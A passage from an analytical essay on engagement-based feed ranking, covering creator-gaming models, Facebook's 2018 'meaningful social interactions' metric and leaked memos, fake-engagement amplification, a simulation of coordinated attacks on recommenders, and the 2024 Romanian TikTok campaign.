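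The next table shows the average post a user sees in this two-creator example as the price of gaming changes. It also shows the results of ranking by quality alone and of ranking at random.

| Ranking | Quality | Gaming | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, γ = 0 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.76 | 0.01 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.93 | 0.12 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
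| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As gaming gets more expensive, the quality that users see goes down, because creators still have to game to win and can't spend that money on quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who are all alike and whose baseline α isn't too low. They suggest that a platform could raise quality by making gaming cheaper, for instance by publishing its ranking formula.

But in the table, users are slightly better off when gaming takes creators a lot of effort, even though quality is lower, because they see much less gaming. When gaming takes no effort, users get the same quality as under a perfect quality ranking but zero utility, because creators add gaming until the post is barely worth reading.

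The suggestion is also weaker when users differ. In one construction with ten levels of tolerance and gaming that takes no effort, engagement ranking gives users an average quality of at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. Each creator targets only a small part of the audience, so they have little reason to invest much.

Random recommendation beats engagement ranking in the table by a wide margin. Under random recommendation, creators make no effort because effort doesn't affect who gets shown, and users get the baseline of 1. This result depends on effortless posts being worth something. If α is zero or negative and all users are identical, they get nothing under either ranking. With two types of user, engagement ranking wins in some cases and random recommendation wins in others. The paper therefore proves that engagement ranking can be worse than chance, but not that it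 is in general.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators invest more in quality when they are ranked on it. This can happen when users vary enough in their tolerance, but never when users are identical. To rank by quality, though, a platform would first have to measure it, perhaps from occasional user feedback.

The model assumes that users know whether a post is worth their time before they open it. I would question this assumption first, because clickbait works when users don't know. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, but the assumption is the only thing in the model that forces a creator who games to supply quality as well. If users could judge a post only after opening it, the gaming-only post in the first table could win, at least until people stopped trusting its author. The model fits an offensive tone, which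 readers notice at once, better than it fits a misleading headline.

### Angry tweets and likes

Immorlica and colleagues checked the first prediction, that quality and gaming rise together, against an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users. Each had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. The authors used the reader's rating of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, as the measure of gaming, and the number of likes as the measure of quality. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are zero when there is no relationship:

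| Tweets | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

These figures are all positive but small, and all but the last are statistically significant. In the engagement feed, the figure is higher for all tweets combined than for political or non-political tweets separately, so part of the combined figure probably comes from political tweets being both angrier and more liked than the rest.

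The larger problem is using likes to measure quality. Likes are a form of engagement, and the argument is about whether engagement can stand in for quality. If people like angry tweets because they enjoy seeing the other side insulted, those tweets would get more likes even if they were no better than calm ones, and the correlation would look the same. Likes also depend on how many followers an author has and how widely the platform has already shown the tweet. The result is compatible with the model, but critics would expect the same result without it.

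### Three criteria for choosing weights

If some kinds of engagement are easier to game than others, a platform could give those less weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study how to do this. They compare behaviours such as clicks, likes and shares on three criteria:

- **Faithfulness to value** is how much more likely a user is to take the action on a better item than on a worse one. A like scores higher than a click, because people click on plenty of things they turn out not to value.
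- **Resistance to strategy** is how expensive it is for a producer to push the action up without improving the item.
- **Noise** is how much the system's predictions of the action vary because it learned them from limited data. Rare actions are usually noisier.

In the model, two producers compete for one user, who does best when the platform shows the better item first. Without gaming, the best weight for each behaviour is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its noise, measured as variance. Faithful behaviours are often noisy. For example, if a click has a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, and a follow has a faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6 (invented numbers), the follow's best weight is half the click's. Although the follow is three times as faithful to value, the system predicts it much less accurately.

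Companies have resolved this conflict in different ways. Milli and colleagues note that YouTube shifted from views towards explicit signals, such as likes and dislikes, to curb clickbait titles. Netflix instead came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, because it had much more viewing data.

Gaming adds a second conflict. The effort a producer puts into each behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. If a follow is ten times as hard to manipulate as a click, the weights in the example would make producers put 20 times as much effort into clicks. Both producers make the same effort, so neither moves up the ranking, and both would be better off if the platform moved weight to the follow.

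Gaming doesn't affect the user in this model, because the producers' efforts cancel out and the items end up in the same order as they would without it. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how well they resist gaming. Producers, unlike users, also benefit from noise. When rankings are nearly random, manipulation gains producers little, so they waste less effort on it.

The conclusion that users are indifferent to gaming is hard to believe, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that manipulation costs both producers the same. A clickbait site has lower costs than a newspaper with a reputation to protect, so it would game more, and the extra effort wouldn't cancel out. The other is that gaming doesn't make an item worse. Immorlica and colleagues assume that it does, so in their model users lose even if every creator games equally and the order never changes. A platform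 that cares about its users should therefore look at all three criteria, even though the formula for the user's best weights includes only two.

Milli and colleagues also tried their formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, using the like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger reactions. They treated a "love" as a sign of real value and scored each of the other reactions by its correlation with love. For each month of 2017, they calculated weights and used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links. They compared the results with two alternatives, one that ignored noise and one that copied Facebook's weights, which counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like.

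Their weights produced the most value by this measure. That comparison has the same weakness as the Twitter test, because a love reaction is itself engagement. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, which is more impressive because those judgements came from fact-checkers and expert ratings. But the links had already been posted, so nobody had chosen them to score well under the new weights. If Facebook had adopted the weights, publishers could have started posting things designed to attract "love" and "wow" reactions. Publishers and political parties did tell Facebook that its 2018 ranking changes affected what they posted, as the next section describes.

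### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Companies often say that they can't publish their ranking methods because people would game them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine this defence for automated decisions in general, including those about loans and jobs. They argue that disclosing something seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

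1. The measure is a loose enough proxy to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

A rude last sentence that attracts replies meets all four conditions, so a platform that announces a high weight for replies helps people who want to provoke. Much other information fails at least one condition. A creator can't change the platform's objective, training data or type of model. Publishing a spam filter's error rate without revealing what triggers the filter also does little to help spammers.

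Cofone and Strandburg also point out that companies have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Hiding a formula from spammers also prevents the public from seeing whether the company chose a poor proxy because it was profitable. They therefore don't think companies should decide alone what to disclose. One alternative is to give auditors the parts that people could game and publish the rest.

Secrecy protects a ranking target less when the target is easier to work out without being told. The students learned by copying. Similarly, in a case that Cofone and Strandburg cite, Uber drivers used online communities to work out ways around the company's system, and Uber kept changing the system to close the loopholes it found. Outside researchers can also recover part of a ranking rule. The Reddit audit, for example, measured how the rate of comments affected a post's rank, and *Examining Algorithmic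 Curation* presents this as useful to creators who would otherwise have to guess.

Keeping the ranking formula secret may give an unfair advantage to businesses that run hundreds of accounts, because they can test many versions of a post and soon find out what works, which someone with one account and a job can't do. Publishing the formula removes some of that advantage, though it also helps newcomers who only want to game the ranking.

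Changing the formula often, as X does, makes exact optimisation harder. But a creator only needs to know which kinds of post do well, and new weights may not change that. In the worked example from the first section, the contentious post outscores the photograph under both the 2023 and the August 2026 weights.

Immorlica and colleagues go further than most supporters of disclosure by arguing that it could improve content. They reason that creators who don't have to work out the formula will have more effort to put into quality. But γ in their model is a cost that creators incur for each unit of gaming, whereas they have to learn the formula only once, so publishing it might leave γ almost unchanged. And in the example above, a lower γ improved posts but increased gaming so much that users were worse off. Accountability is a stronger reason for disclosure than improving the feed.

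### Rewarding effort without rewarding gaming

If a platform stopped rewarding performance to end gaming, creators would have less reason to make anything good. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) treats exposure as a prize that a platform divides among creators by rank. In this model, if everyone gets an equal share, the only stable outcome is that nobody makes any effort. Random recommendation in the earlier table has the same flaw, but the generous baseline for effortless posts hides it.

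The best way to divide exposure among creators depends on the platform's goal. To maximise the quality that users see, the platform should give all exposure to the top-ranked creator. To maximise the average quality of everything on the platform, it should share exposure equally among all creators except the last, provided that each improvement in quality takes more effort than the one before. To pursue a mix of both goals, it should give the top creator at least as much exposure as each creator in the middle, give those in the middle equal exposure, and give the last creator none.

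Ranking by relevance can also remove the reward for effort. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) describes a platform that shows each viewer everything in their favourite category, regardless of quality. Since a lazy football video reaches as many football fans as a careful one, creators stop trying, quality collapses, and viewers leave. This is a short illustration at the start of the paper rather than one of its theorems, and it assumes that creators work only for attention. People who post for their friends might keep trying anyway, but the paper cites evidence from Reddit that anonymous creators respond strongly to attention even when they have little chance of money or reputation.

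Adding a minimum quality standard restores some of the incentive. Able creators do just enough to meet it, and the others drop out. The ranking that earns the platform the most also sometimes shows people posts that aren't worth their time, because the extra audience encourages the creator to make better posts for other viewers. Chen and colleagues call these recommendations attention subsidies. They are another reason a feed may differ from what a user wants, and they would exist even if nobody gamed the ranking.

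Creator competition looks much more benign in models that leave gaming out. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, assume that engagement equals the user's utility. Creators competing for engagement then each specialise in one feature of content, and in simulations both creators and users do best when the platform shows each user the closest match. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, let creators adjust their content to tastes that the platform has estimated from noisy data. They find that the platform should usually fit those estimates more closely to each user's behaviour than it would if content were fixed. This advice depends on behaviour revealing taste, so following it is risky if creators can manufacture the behaviour.

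The models that reward quality have a similar gap. Golrezaei and colleagues assume that the platform can sort posts by quality, and Chen and colleagues assume that it can observe each post's quality. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that platforms show new content to a sample of viewers and infer its quality from engagement data. But the producers in *After One-Click Video* have learned to pass these trial viewings.

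## How Facebook's 2018 metric changed what publishers and parties posted

Models of gaming assume that people who post respond to whatever a feed rewards. Facebook's overhaul of its News Feed in January 2018 is the best-documented real case, because the company's researchers asked political parties how they had responded and publishers wrote in to complain. The researchers' memos became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

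If the theory is right, posts that start arguments should have reached more people after the overhaul, and publishers and parties should have published more of them. The evidence about reach is better than the evidence about what they posted.

### Why Facebook changed its target

Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to order the feed. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that it would now also favour posts it predicted would "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching things on Facebook, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected time on the site to fall. Facebook told investors that changes at the end of 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut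 use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

Employees also discussed a motive that the company didn't advertise, which was the fear that users would eventually leave. The Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz write in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own, such as a photo and a paragraph about a dog that had died. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why", though they came to think that professional video was part of the cause.

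The two motives were compatible. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," an employee said in a training video, which is roughly the argument for measuring retention. Facebook was giving up some viewing time, which passive video easily raises, for interactions it thought people valued more. So the overhaul was partly an attempt to bring engagement closer to what people valued.

### Points for interaction

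Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The points measured how much interaction the feed had produced, and Facebook arranged the feed to maximize that interaction.

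As with replies on Twitter, a furious comment earned as many points as a kind one. Facebook tried to fix this. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal note on how to avoid counting bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments, and a discussion of whether sticker comments should earn fewer points.

The feed also included a component called "downstream MSI". In the formula described at the start, a post's score for a viewer depends on what that viewer will do. Downstream MSI added what other people might do later, so a post ranked higher if the model predicted that people would comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

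Facebook's exact calculation isn't public, but an example with invented numbers shows why reshares could matter so much. Suppose a user has a 1 per cent chance of resharing a post, and a reshare would lead to 20 significant comments further along the chain. Those comments would earn 600 points, so the chance of a reshare adds 6 expected points. A 50 per cent chance that the user likes the post adds only 0.5. A post could therefore rank high in someone's feed mainly because strangers would argue about it, even if that person had little interest in it.

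Facebook researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist there proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018 to say that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant and none of the shares had text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same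 as 545,000 likes.

Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that junk science, disturbing news and gross images also did well. He had learned what did well from BuzzFeed's figures and from watching other publishers' posts, much as the students in the search experiment learned from the winning texts.

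Peretti was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed had lost from the overhaul. Its traffic fell 13 per cent from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018. But Breitbart, a hard-right site that published plenty of divisive material, lost 46 per cent. These figures don't contradict the email, because Facebook had lowered the rank of publishers in general, and a site could lose much of its audience while its angriest posts still did better than its calm ones.

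In the best-known example, two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". They did not name the party. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but ultimately "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints to Facebook. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. This is a more serious claim than a change of tone, but the published accounts give no examples.

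### Checking what the parties said

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, examined public posts by Poland's main parties for a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes (2021) also ran. Positive and negative posts were both widely shared before 2018, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to be widely shared. This supports the parties' complaint about what Facebook rewarded.

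The parties' posts are harder to reconcile with the claim that the 2018 change made them more negative. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, became more negative in 2015, when it lost power, three years before Facebook changed its metric. The main page of Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive after 2018. The team that reported 80 per cent negative posts may have worked for a smaller party or counted pages other than the official one. Batorski looked only at official pages, and said that much of the conflict took place elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology" did not appear on its main account.

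So the 80 per cent figure is still one team's estimate of its own behaviour, given to the company it was blaming. There is also no control group, because Facebook didn't keep any Polish parties on the old ranking. The evidence from Spain is weaker. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. But it started counting at the time of the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, and those clashes could explain the whole rise.

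Confederation, a far-right Polish party founded in late 2018, did well under the new metric. By 2021 it had 664,000 followers, the most of any party in Poland, despite holding only 11 seats in parliament. The head of its social media team called Facebook's system a "hate algorithm" and added, "I think we are good with emotional messages." But the party also had younger and keener supporters than most, which would have helped it under almost any ranking.

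Comparing Facebook with another platform gives a better test of reach. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled compared with those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with the Republican pages had jumped by autumn 2018 on Facebook but not on Twitter. A general surge of Republican enthusiasm should have appeared on both. But something else could have changed on Facebook that year, and Reuning said the team could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. The study also measured how far posts spread, which doesn't show whether they became nastier.

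For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,115 American users, listed the public pages and groups they followed, and collected 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups, covering 2012 to 2023. They used the trend before January 2018 to estimate what share of posts would have been political without the overhaul. The actual share was 15.5 per cent higher than that estimate in the first year and 22.1 per cent higher by the fourth. These are relative increases, so a share of 18 per cent would have become about 21 per cent after one year.

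The number of political posts barely changed, but their share rose because there were fewer posts about everything else. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the overhaul filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but they counted what pages published, and a ranking formula can't remove posts from a page. If their estimate is right, a likelier explanation is that pages about cookery or football posted less once fewer people saw their posts. That would also be a response to the ranking, though a less conspicuous one than the anger Peretti described. The later figures are less reliable because the period includes the pandemic and a presidential election, which no trend from before 2018 could have predicted.

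### The angry reaction

Facebook's own tests avoid some of these difficulties, because the company could change one part of the formula and see how people's feeds changed. The best-known test concerns the reaction emojis (love, haha, wow, sad and angry), each of which the ranking counted as five likes from 2017. A staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

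Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that press coverage implied Facebook had singled out anger, when all five emojis had the same weight. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts overall. Both points are fair, but the site-wide average includes many posts that have nothing to do with politics, such as baby photographs. Angry reactions cluster on political news, and Nieman Lab (2021) recalled an earlier report that they dominated many pages, with Fox News drawing the most. An editor choosing between two political stories could have gained a good deal by choosing the one that made people angrier.

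Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in steps, and by 1 October 2020 it was zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

The result doesn't show how much anger contributed on its own, though. According to Techdirt, Facebook also reduced the weight of the other emoji reactions in 2020, to 1.5 likes for haha and wow and 2 for love and sad. Posts could also still earn points from angry comments after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. Under the 2018 point system, a significant comment had added six times as many points as an emoji reaction.

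### Downstream scoring and the limits of demotion

In early tests on civic and health posts, giving downstream scoring less weight helped curb false content. Facebook made that change for both subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but that Stepanov told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

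Facebook's use of meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a metric is an example of Goodhart's law. The company adopted MSI as a sign that people were getting something worthwhile from the site. Two years later, it could reject a proposal to improve what they saw because the proposal lowered MSI.

Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores, but this failed for the highest-scoring posts. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. According to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion. If the next-best post in someone's feed scored 1,000, a post with a billion points would still rank first after its score was halved. Facebook would have to divide the original score by more than a million to move the post down one place.

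Facebook meant its penalty to cancel the advantage of harmful posts, but halving a post's score drops it below only those rivals that had more than half as many points. That works when scores are close together. When scores have no cap, a few posts can be so far ahead that halving their scores doesn't change their rank, so the penalty was too weak for the harmful posts with the largest advantage. A cap would have limited how far ahead a post could get.

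All of these tests changed which existing posts people saw. They are good evidence that the formula had been promoting harmful material, but they don't show whether publishers or parties went back to calmer posts once the reward shrank.

### Selected documents and Facebook's reply

The leaked documents are a selection, and only part of that selection is public. Cameron and colleagues worked with outside experts to redact the files they published, and left out two parts of the series that explains the MSI metric. Much of the rest is employees arguing with each other. Many of the harshest memos came from people whose job was to look for harm, but they were writing for colleagues who could check the numbers, and they had little to gain from making their employer's product look worse than it was.

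They also recorded benefits. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell as Facebook had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of rewarding comments and reshares outweighed the benefits. The emphasis on friends seems to have done roughly what Facebook wanted, while the points for comments and reshares worked against it.

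Facebook replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, added that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook was popular. The company has since also cited the 2020 election experiments, which are evidence about polarisation. *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) gives the company's reading of them. But the parties' complaint was narrower. A party may post more attacks because attacks reach more people, even if its voters become no more hostile.

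Zuckerberg also called it "deeply illogical" to suggest that Facebook deliberately promoted anger for profit, saying that advertisers don't want to appear next to it. What the memos describe could have happened without any such intention. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said Facebook had hoped to bring people together but had built something too complex for it to see how the change might backfire. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that with any optimisation "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

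### Political posts on Facebook since 2021

Facebook began to treat political posts separately in February 2021, when it tested showing fewer of them. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) is a public log of the changes that followed. From August 2021 Facebook gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more to the chance of negative feedback. It applied the lower weights for comments and shares worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023 it said it was continuing to rank these posts less by engagement and more by what users said in surveys they found informative or worth their time.

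These changes reduced reactions to news much more than the 2018 overhaul had. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 American news organisations and estimated that reactions to a typical post fell by about a fifth, from 1,963 in the year before the overhaul to 1,551 in the two years after it. Between 2021 and 2024 they fell by 78 per cent, while reactions to pages run by shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies rose. The news organisations kept posting at much the same rate throughout, which is a useful check on the theory because it means publishers can lose most of their reactions on a platform without posting less.

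In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended the special treatment. Reactions to a typical news post then almost doubled, from 633 to 1,193, but only outlets of low and medium quality gained. Talaga and colleagues had data only up to mid-February, so the first weeks of Donald Trump's second presidency may account for some of the rise.

Meta's policy in 2026 is *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025. Under it, Facebook treats political posts "more like other types of content" and may recommend them from accounts a user doesn't follow, though users can ask for less. Meta gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell whether comments and shares again lift a political post as much as any other. Iyer (2025), who had worked on such problems at Meta for more than four years, raised that question within days of the reversal. In *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on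 the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, Iyer thought it mattered more than the end of the company's fact-checking programme, which drew most of the attention. Since October 2026, users have also been able to tell Facebook in writing what they most want in their feeds, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026), so Facebook can rank posts using stated preferences as well as clicks.

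## Fake engagement and coordinated campaigns

The publishers and parties that adapted to Facebook's 2018 metric wanted reactions from real readers. Someone who wants reach can also fake reactions, or organise people to react and hide the coordination. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement is vulnerable to all these tactics because it learns from records of behaviour and has little information about why people acted.

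### What counts as manipulating a recommender

Manipulating a recommender means getting it to show content more widely by giving it misleading evidence of what people want. Four practices can raise a post's rank, but they mislead to different degrees:

| Practice | Who reacts | What is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement bait | Real users, on impulse or because the post asks them to | The reaction says little about the post's value |
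| Inauthentic engagement | Fake, paid or automated accounts | The interest does not exist |
| Covert organising of real people | Real users following instructions | The reactions look independent |
| Open campaigning | Real users who are open about what they are doing | Usually nothing, at least for the audience |

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. If 5,000 fans agree on a public forum to play a new song all day, they are campaigning openly. If each fan plays it from ten accounts, 45,000 of the apparent listeners don't exist, and the engagement is inauthentic. If each fan uses one account but the record label secretly directs them, they are a covertly organised group, even though every account belongs to a real person. The platform's records could be identical for the open campaign and the secretly directed one, so software that looks only at behaviour can't tell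 them apart.

Even when fans coordinate openly, they mislead the ranking a little, since a day of plays by devoted fans is poor evidence of what anyone else would enjoy. But platforms' rules usually apply only when there is deception. In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher of Facebook defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as groups of pages or people working together to "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the company has since narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors". Citizens who post from their own accounts on a campaign's secret instructions may therefore fall outside the rule.

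Engagement bait is the mildest of the three deceptive practices, and a platform can treat it as a ranking problem. For example, X labels posts that push people to reply, to keep predicted replies from raising their rank.

### How a small false signal grows

A manipulator needs only a few early fake likes if they get a video shown to real people, whose reactions then keep it spreading. Faking enough likes to match a popular video would be expensive and easy to notice.

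A simple model shows when this works. Suppose each reaction to a video earns it *s* more showings, and a share *r* of the real people who see it react. Each showing then leads to m = r × s further showings. If *m* is below 1, a push that starts with N showings produces this many in total:

total showings = N / (1 − m)

If each reaction leads to 15 showings (an invented number), a hundred fake reactions produce 1,500 showings to real people. If 6 per cent of those people react, each reaction leads to an average of 0.9 new ones (*m* = 0.9), and the video ends up with 15,000 showings. If only 3 per cent react, it gets about 2,700. If 7 per cent react, *m* is above 1, and the video spreads until it runs out of interested viewers.

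Fake engagement helps most when a post is already close to spreading by itself, and it does little for a post that nobody likes. It therefore complements provocation, because a post that provokes many real viewers gains more from the same amount of fake engagement. Real feeds don't show a post a fixed number of times per reaction, and interest usually falls as a post moves beyond the people most likely to enjoy it.

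On platforms that recommend posts from strangers, a campaign can reach many people without a large following. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found 17 accounts that had created 417 videos in seven days promoting the Moldovan politician Vasile Costiuc and his party. The videos drew many views, although none of the accounts had more than about 1,000 followers.

### Simulated attacks with and without the fakes

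On a real platform, nobody can see how a post would have done without the fake accounts. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) addresses this problem by simulating the same feed with and without an attack, using the same users, items and random seed both times.

The main experiments have 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, 40 of which are the attackers' targets. At each of 30 steps, the coordinated accounts interact with the targets, the recommender updates, and every ordinary user gets a list of ten items. These users then click, like, comment on or share the items with probabilities that depend on factors such as their interests and an item's popularity. The recommender updates again before the next step.

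Li and colleagues measure the proportion of ordinary users' recommendations that the targets occupy, which they call the exposure version of the "algorithmic penetration rate". The lift is this proportion minus the proportion in the run without an attack. They also measure the proportion of ordinary users' engagement that goes to the targets, counting a comment twice as much as a click or a like, and a share three times as much. The engagement measure is less reliable because it depends on how the simulated users behave, whereas the exposure measure comes directly from the recommendation lists.

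They tested three kinds of ranking on historical data about news, films and music. One ranked at random, one by popularity, and one by a mix of signals that included each user's interests, popularity, freshness and the behaviour of other users. The stronger of two attacks had this effect, in percentage points of all the recommendations that ordinary users received:

| Data | Random | Popularity | Mixed signals |
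|---|---|---|---|
| News (MIND) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

In the most extreme case, the attack gave the targets about 141 more of each user's 300 recommendations. The zeros under random ranking are mainly a check that the targets didn't gain just by being in the pool, because no attack of this kind could influence a ranking that ignores behaviour.

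The lift from planted profiles differed widely between recommendation methods. Two versions of matrix factorisation, a standard technique that infers tastes from patterns in past choices, gave lifts of 25.9 and 1.5 points on the same music data. Another recommender, which learns from the network of links between users and items, showed essentially no lift until planted profiles reached 20 per cent. At 25 per cent the lift was about 3.5 points, and only when the profiles had also interacted with other films. Vulnerability therefore depends heavily on which signals a system uses and how it learns from them, and can't be predicted just from knowing that a feed ranks by engagement.

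The attack was also large for such a small audience. The coordinated accounts made 1,120 interactions with the targets, more than five for every simulated user. When Li and colleagues added users without enlarging the attack, the lift on the music data fell. The paper shows that fake engagement can change what a ranking shows ordinary users, but its percentages can't be applied to TikTok or X.

### The TikTok campaign in Romania

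Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 per cent of the vote. Polls in early November had put him below 1 per cent. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok.

Several kinds of promotion went on at once. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) sorts them into fake engagement, undisclosed influencer marketing, and money sent as gifts during livestreams.

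There is good evidence for the influencer campaign. In its *Information Note*, the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs counted about 130 TikTok accounts whose videos described an ideal president without naming one. Most did not mark the videos as paid, and the usual rate was about 400 lei per 20,000 followers. Comments under the videos then named Georgescu, and the ministry suspected that many came from fake accounts. Most of the influencers didn't know whom they were promoting. According to Brussels Signal's *French watchdog warns against Romanian style digital interference* (2025), the comments were apparently meant both to name him and to trigger TikTok's recommendations.

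A rival party may have paid for these videos. Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, reports that the outlet Snoop.ro found the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for the campaign through a communications agency. The BBC later reported that Romania's tax authority had also concluded that the party paid. These findings don't explain how the campaign came to help Georgescu.

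Other supporters were volunteers. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a Telegram channel that told subscribers which hashtags and comments to post. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most joined after the vote. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had used one campaign hashtag in every video. TikTok identified 76 that existed only to promote Georgescu, and linked most of the others to real people who posted voluntarily.

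TikTok also confirmed that one man, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to users whose accounts promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared that his campaign spent nothing. The intelligence service also criticized the recommender, saying that TikTok had classed pro-Georgescu posts as entertainment and shown them freely while heavily filtering posts by other candidates.

The most disputed claim is that 25,000 accounts directly associated with the campaign became very active two weeks before the vote. The service found that the accounts shared no internet addresses and took this as a sign of a deliberate method, although unconnected supporters would also have separate addresses.

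On 6 December, TikTok (2024) reported only one network that focused on Georgescu, with 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. The next day it told the European Commission that it had not found "any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts" associated with his campaign. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, relies on that filing to argue that the case for annulling the election was weak.

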